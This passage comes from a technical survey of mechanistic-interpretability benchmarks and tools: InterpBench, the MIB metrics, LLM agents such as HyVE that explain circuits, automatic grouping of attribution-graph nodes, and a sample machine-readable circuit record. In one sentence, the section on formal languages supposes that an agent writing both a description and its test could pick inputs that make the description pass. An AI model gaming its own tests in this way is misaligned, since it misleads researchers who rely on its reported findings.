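Several benchmarks test circuit-discovery software on networks derived from Tracr. TracrBench adds more of these networks by having language models write RASP programs for Tracr to compile. Because compiled weights are unlike trained ones, *InterpBench* (2024) trains new networks to imitate the compiled ones. It trains them so that swapping an activation inside the known circuit has the effect the circuit predicts, and swapping one outside it has no effect. The benchmark consists of 85 such networks and a small one trained on a simplified indirect-object circuit. All of them met both requirements on every validation test.

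A search method gives each connection a score and is usually judged by AUROC, the probability that a random connection from the true circuit scores higher than a random one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5. In August 2026, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* reported a median AUROC of 0.946 on 16 networks for a graph neural network trained on the circuits of other networks. A method fitted to each network separately reached 0.950. The researchers also tried to make InterpBench-style networks from 30 TracrBench programs, but only 8 passed their check. The benchmark may therefore favour programs that are easy to train into a network.

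Success on these networks may not transfer to ordinary language models. Unlike them, these networks have no normalisation layers, and their training suppresses the influence of everything outside the circuit.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) scores methods by how well the circuits they find perform, because nobody knows the correct circuits for ordinary language models. It uses four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B, and its tasks are identifying indirect objects, doing arithmetic and answering two sets of multiple-choice questions. Every prompt comes with a fixed replacement input, which removes one of the choices that made earlier scores hard to compare. Part of the test data is private.

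Let $m$ be the margin between the right answer to the prompt and the right answer to its replacement. The score of a circuit $C$ in a network $N$ is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $\varnothing$ is the network with every component's activation taken from the replacement input. If the margins are 4 for the network, −4 for $\varnothing$ and 2 for the circuit, then $f = 6/8 = 0.75$. MIB calculates $f$ for circuits that contain a share $k$ of the connections, from 0.1% up to all of them, and combines the results into two areas:

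$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that favour the right answer. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is lower for circuits that behave like the network, and a score of 0 means a perfect match.

Both measures give most of their weight to large circuits, because half the range of $k$ lies above 50%. If a method's circuits recover nothing with up to 2% of the connections and everything from 5% upwards, its CMD is still about 0.035. Choosing connections at random gives a CMD of about 0.75, the same value as when circuits recover nothing at 50% and the full network recovers everything.

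In November 2025, Arad and colleagues reported on a competition in which three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the best CMD was 0.02, but existing methods had already reached 0.02 or 0.03. The hardest test was a set of school science questions in Llama-3.1-8B, where the best score was 0.18. No method was best overall. A method that discards connections whose effects change sign between samples did especially well on CMD. An ensemble in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) that averages the scores of several search methods did best on CPR. Its CPR of 2.43 for GPT-2 small means that its circuits gave the right name a much larger advantage over the wrong one than the full network did. Such circuits are useful for finding helpful components but describe the network poorly.

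The benchmark also gives evidence that results on known circuits may not transfer to other networks. Mueller and colleagues tested exact patching, which measures each connection's effect without approximation. It had the best CMD on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, but its AUROC on a network with a known indirect-object circuit was 0.28, worse than guessing. They used fewer examples for this slow method, which may be part of the reason.

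MIB's circuits are also coarse. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) points out that they consist of whole heads and MLP layers. Neither CPR nor CMD would detect the lack of specificity that Li and Subramani found in such circuits.

A second track scores alignment maps with interchange interventions. For two-digit addition in Llama-3.1-8B, distributed alignment search found a "carry the 1" variable with 65% accuracy at the best layer and 54% on average. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than the network's own dimensions. In the competition, one team raised the average accuracy for a city's continent from 75% to 84% by using non-linear functions during the search. The non-linear representation dilemma applies here too, and Arad and colleagues call for more controls.

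### Agents that explain circuits

After a search has found a circuit, someone still has to explain it. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested how well language models do this. They labelled all 163 components in 84 *InterpBench* circuits, using the original RASP programs. They excluded the indirect-object networks because a language model might remember published explanations. Their agent, HyVE, receives the circuit and some example inputs and outputs, and then examines one component at a time:

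1. It writes and runs Python code to inspect the component's activations or attention.
2. It proposes a hypothesis about what the component does.
3. It designs and runs an intervention to test the hypothesis. If the result refutes the hypothesis, it returns to step 2, for up to three rounds.

Finally, it gives each component one of five roles, such as "aggregator", and describes the task that the whole circuit performs.

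| Language model | Correct roles | Description quality (0 to 1) | Correct tasks | Code runs without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

Two language models judged the descriptions and tasks, and the lower score counted. Always choosing the most common role would have been right for 44% of components. In a smaller sample, human judges rated GPT-5.4's intervention plans the soundest, but many of those plans produced no evidence because the code failed. Common errors included wrong array shapes and miscounting positions after the start token.

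A plausible explanation can score well without causal evidence. Skipping the testing in step 3 lowered task accuracy by only 1 to 14 percentage points. On 31 of the circuits, Anthropic's general coding agent, Claude Code, matched HyVE's task accuracy of 77% using the same language model, but it ran an intervention in only 15 cases. In four cases, it inferred the task from the examples without loading the network.

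The ranking changed on a ten-component circuit in Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers. Human judges rated eight of Claude's descriptions correct, six of GPT-5.4's and one of Gemini's, although Gemini had the highest description quality on the benchmark. Gemini often mistook signals correlated with the answer for causes of it. Ten components are a small sample, but the result is another reason to doubt that scores on specially trained networks transfer to models like Llama-3-8B.

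### Grouping nodes automatically

Reading one attribution graph can take an expert about two hours, much of it spent grouping features into supernodes. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) groups them with fixed rules. A language model writes a few prompts that resemble the original but have different content, and software records where each feature is most active. In the original prompt, about the capital of the state containing Dallas, one feature was active on "is" and looked like a detector for that word. In the other prompts it was active on several short words, most strongly just before "capital", so the rules labelled it "say capital".

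For the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B, the rules grouped 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes, while a person had grouped 21 features into five. Birardi and Paulo then tested whether suppressing one state's supernodes and activating another's would make the model name the second state's capital. It did for 73% of 2,450 pairs, compared with 0.7% for random features and 4% for the most influential ones. When the target was Austin, the only case with human-made supernodes, the automatic groups succeeded for 40 of 49 states and the human ones for 38. On questions about painters, the automatic groups succeeded for only 19% of pairs. The researchers tried several combinations of supernodes and several strengths for each pair and counted the best result, which raises these rates.

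Other researchers have language models annotate the graphs directly. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* reports recovering the intermediate step, such as "Texas", for 97 of 100 prompts about capitals. *Circuit Oracle*, by Tan, Kabir and colleagues, describes a system of agents that follows paths through a graph to answer questions about it in ordinary language.

### What agents could do with a formal language

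HyVE writes a hypothesis and then a plan in English, and then writes code, so errors can enter at each step. For example, with the weakest language model, one hypothesis was that an MLP layer detected spam by aggregating features from previous tokens, but the planned test ignored the aggregation. In a language like RASP, software could immediately reject assigning `aggregate` to an MLP, because an MLP layer processes each position separately.

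If a hypothesis were written as a program with an alignment map, software could generate an interchange intervention for each of its variables. An agent would have less code to write, and every variable would be tested. The agent could also search a library for other descriptions that use the same attention heads, or repeat old tests when a new version of the model appears. However, a formal language wouldn't ensure that the test inputs were informative. An agent that writes both a description and its test could choose inputs on which the description passes, so private test data like MIB's would still be necessary.

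### A precedent from brain-inspired computing

Engineers who work on spiking neural networks, whose neurons communicate with brief pulses, also had many incompatible tools. Pedersen, Abreu and colleagues (2024), in *Neuromorphic Intermediate Representation*, linked seven simulators and four hardware platforms through a language with 11 basic operations and three combinations of them. An ideal equation defines each neuron model. For example, the leaky integrator is

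$$\tau \frac{dv}{dt} = (v_{\text{leak}} - v) + R\,i,$$

where the voltage $v$ drifts towards a resting value while an input current $i$ pushes it away. Each platform may approximate the equation in its own way, and none has to support every operation.

One image-recognition network scored between 95.4% and 98.5% on all the platforms that could run it. A recurrent network, in which small differences feed back and grow, scored 95% on the simulator used to train it but only 49% on another platform. Pedersen and colleagues see the language as a way to measure such differences as well as to move networks between platforms.

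Agreeing on a language for neuron models was easier because people had designed the models, and most tools already used the same few. A file in that language also defines the network, so nobody has to test whether it describes the network correctly. The closest equivalent for a transformer is its weights file, which researchers can already share. A circuit language has to describe an existing network at a higher level, where researchers still disagree about the basic units.

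The precedent still suggests starting with a few exactly defined operations, letting each tool support only some of them, and publishing how far each tool departs from the definitions. Pedersen and colleagues also recommend versioning the operations so that old files keep their meaning.

### A sample record

The following record shows what a machine-readable description of the induction circuit might contain. It is an illustration, not an existing standard.

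```
name: induction circuit, standard account
network:
  architecture: 2 layers, 8 attention heads each, no MLPs
  weights: sha256 4be1...07c9
  changes before testing: none
units: whole attention heads
program:
  prev_token = aggregate(select(indices, indices - 1, ==), tokens, "-")
  match      = select(prev_token, tokens, ==)
  induction  = aggregate(match, tokens, "-")
alignment map:
  prev_token: output of head 0.3, as read by the keys of 1.2 and 1.6
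  match:      attention patterns of heads 1.2 and 1.6
  induction:  outputs of heads 1.2 and 1.6
domain:
  inputs: text ending in a token after which induction tends to help
  interventions: swap activations between texts that the
                 program treats as equivalent
tests (share of the induction heads' benefit recovered):
  queries depend only on the current token: 51%
  keys depend only on prev_token:           79%
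  values depend only on the attended token: 90%
  all three claims together:                35%
  threshold: 90%
  result: failed
known failures:
  - queries and keys also use the last three tokens
  - three other heads attend to earlier copies of the current token
  - the program can't average two different matching tokens
  - the program outputs a token, but the heads only raise its logit
```

The domain, the scores and the first two failures come from Redwood Research's causal scrubbing tests. The head numbers (0.3 is head 3 in layer 0), the checksum and the threshold are fictional.

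Software could use this record to repeat the tests on new text, or to compare the standard account with a revised one that recovers 86%. It could also block a connection from `induction` to the indirect-object circuit, because `induction` supplies a token and the indirect-object circuit needs a position. A person would still have to replace the description of the inputs with code that selects suitable text. They would also have to add a function to the alignment map that translates each head's output into a token, since the map currently gives only the heads' locations.
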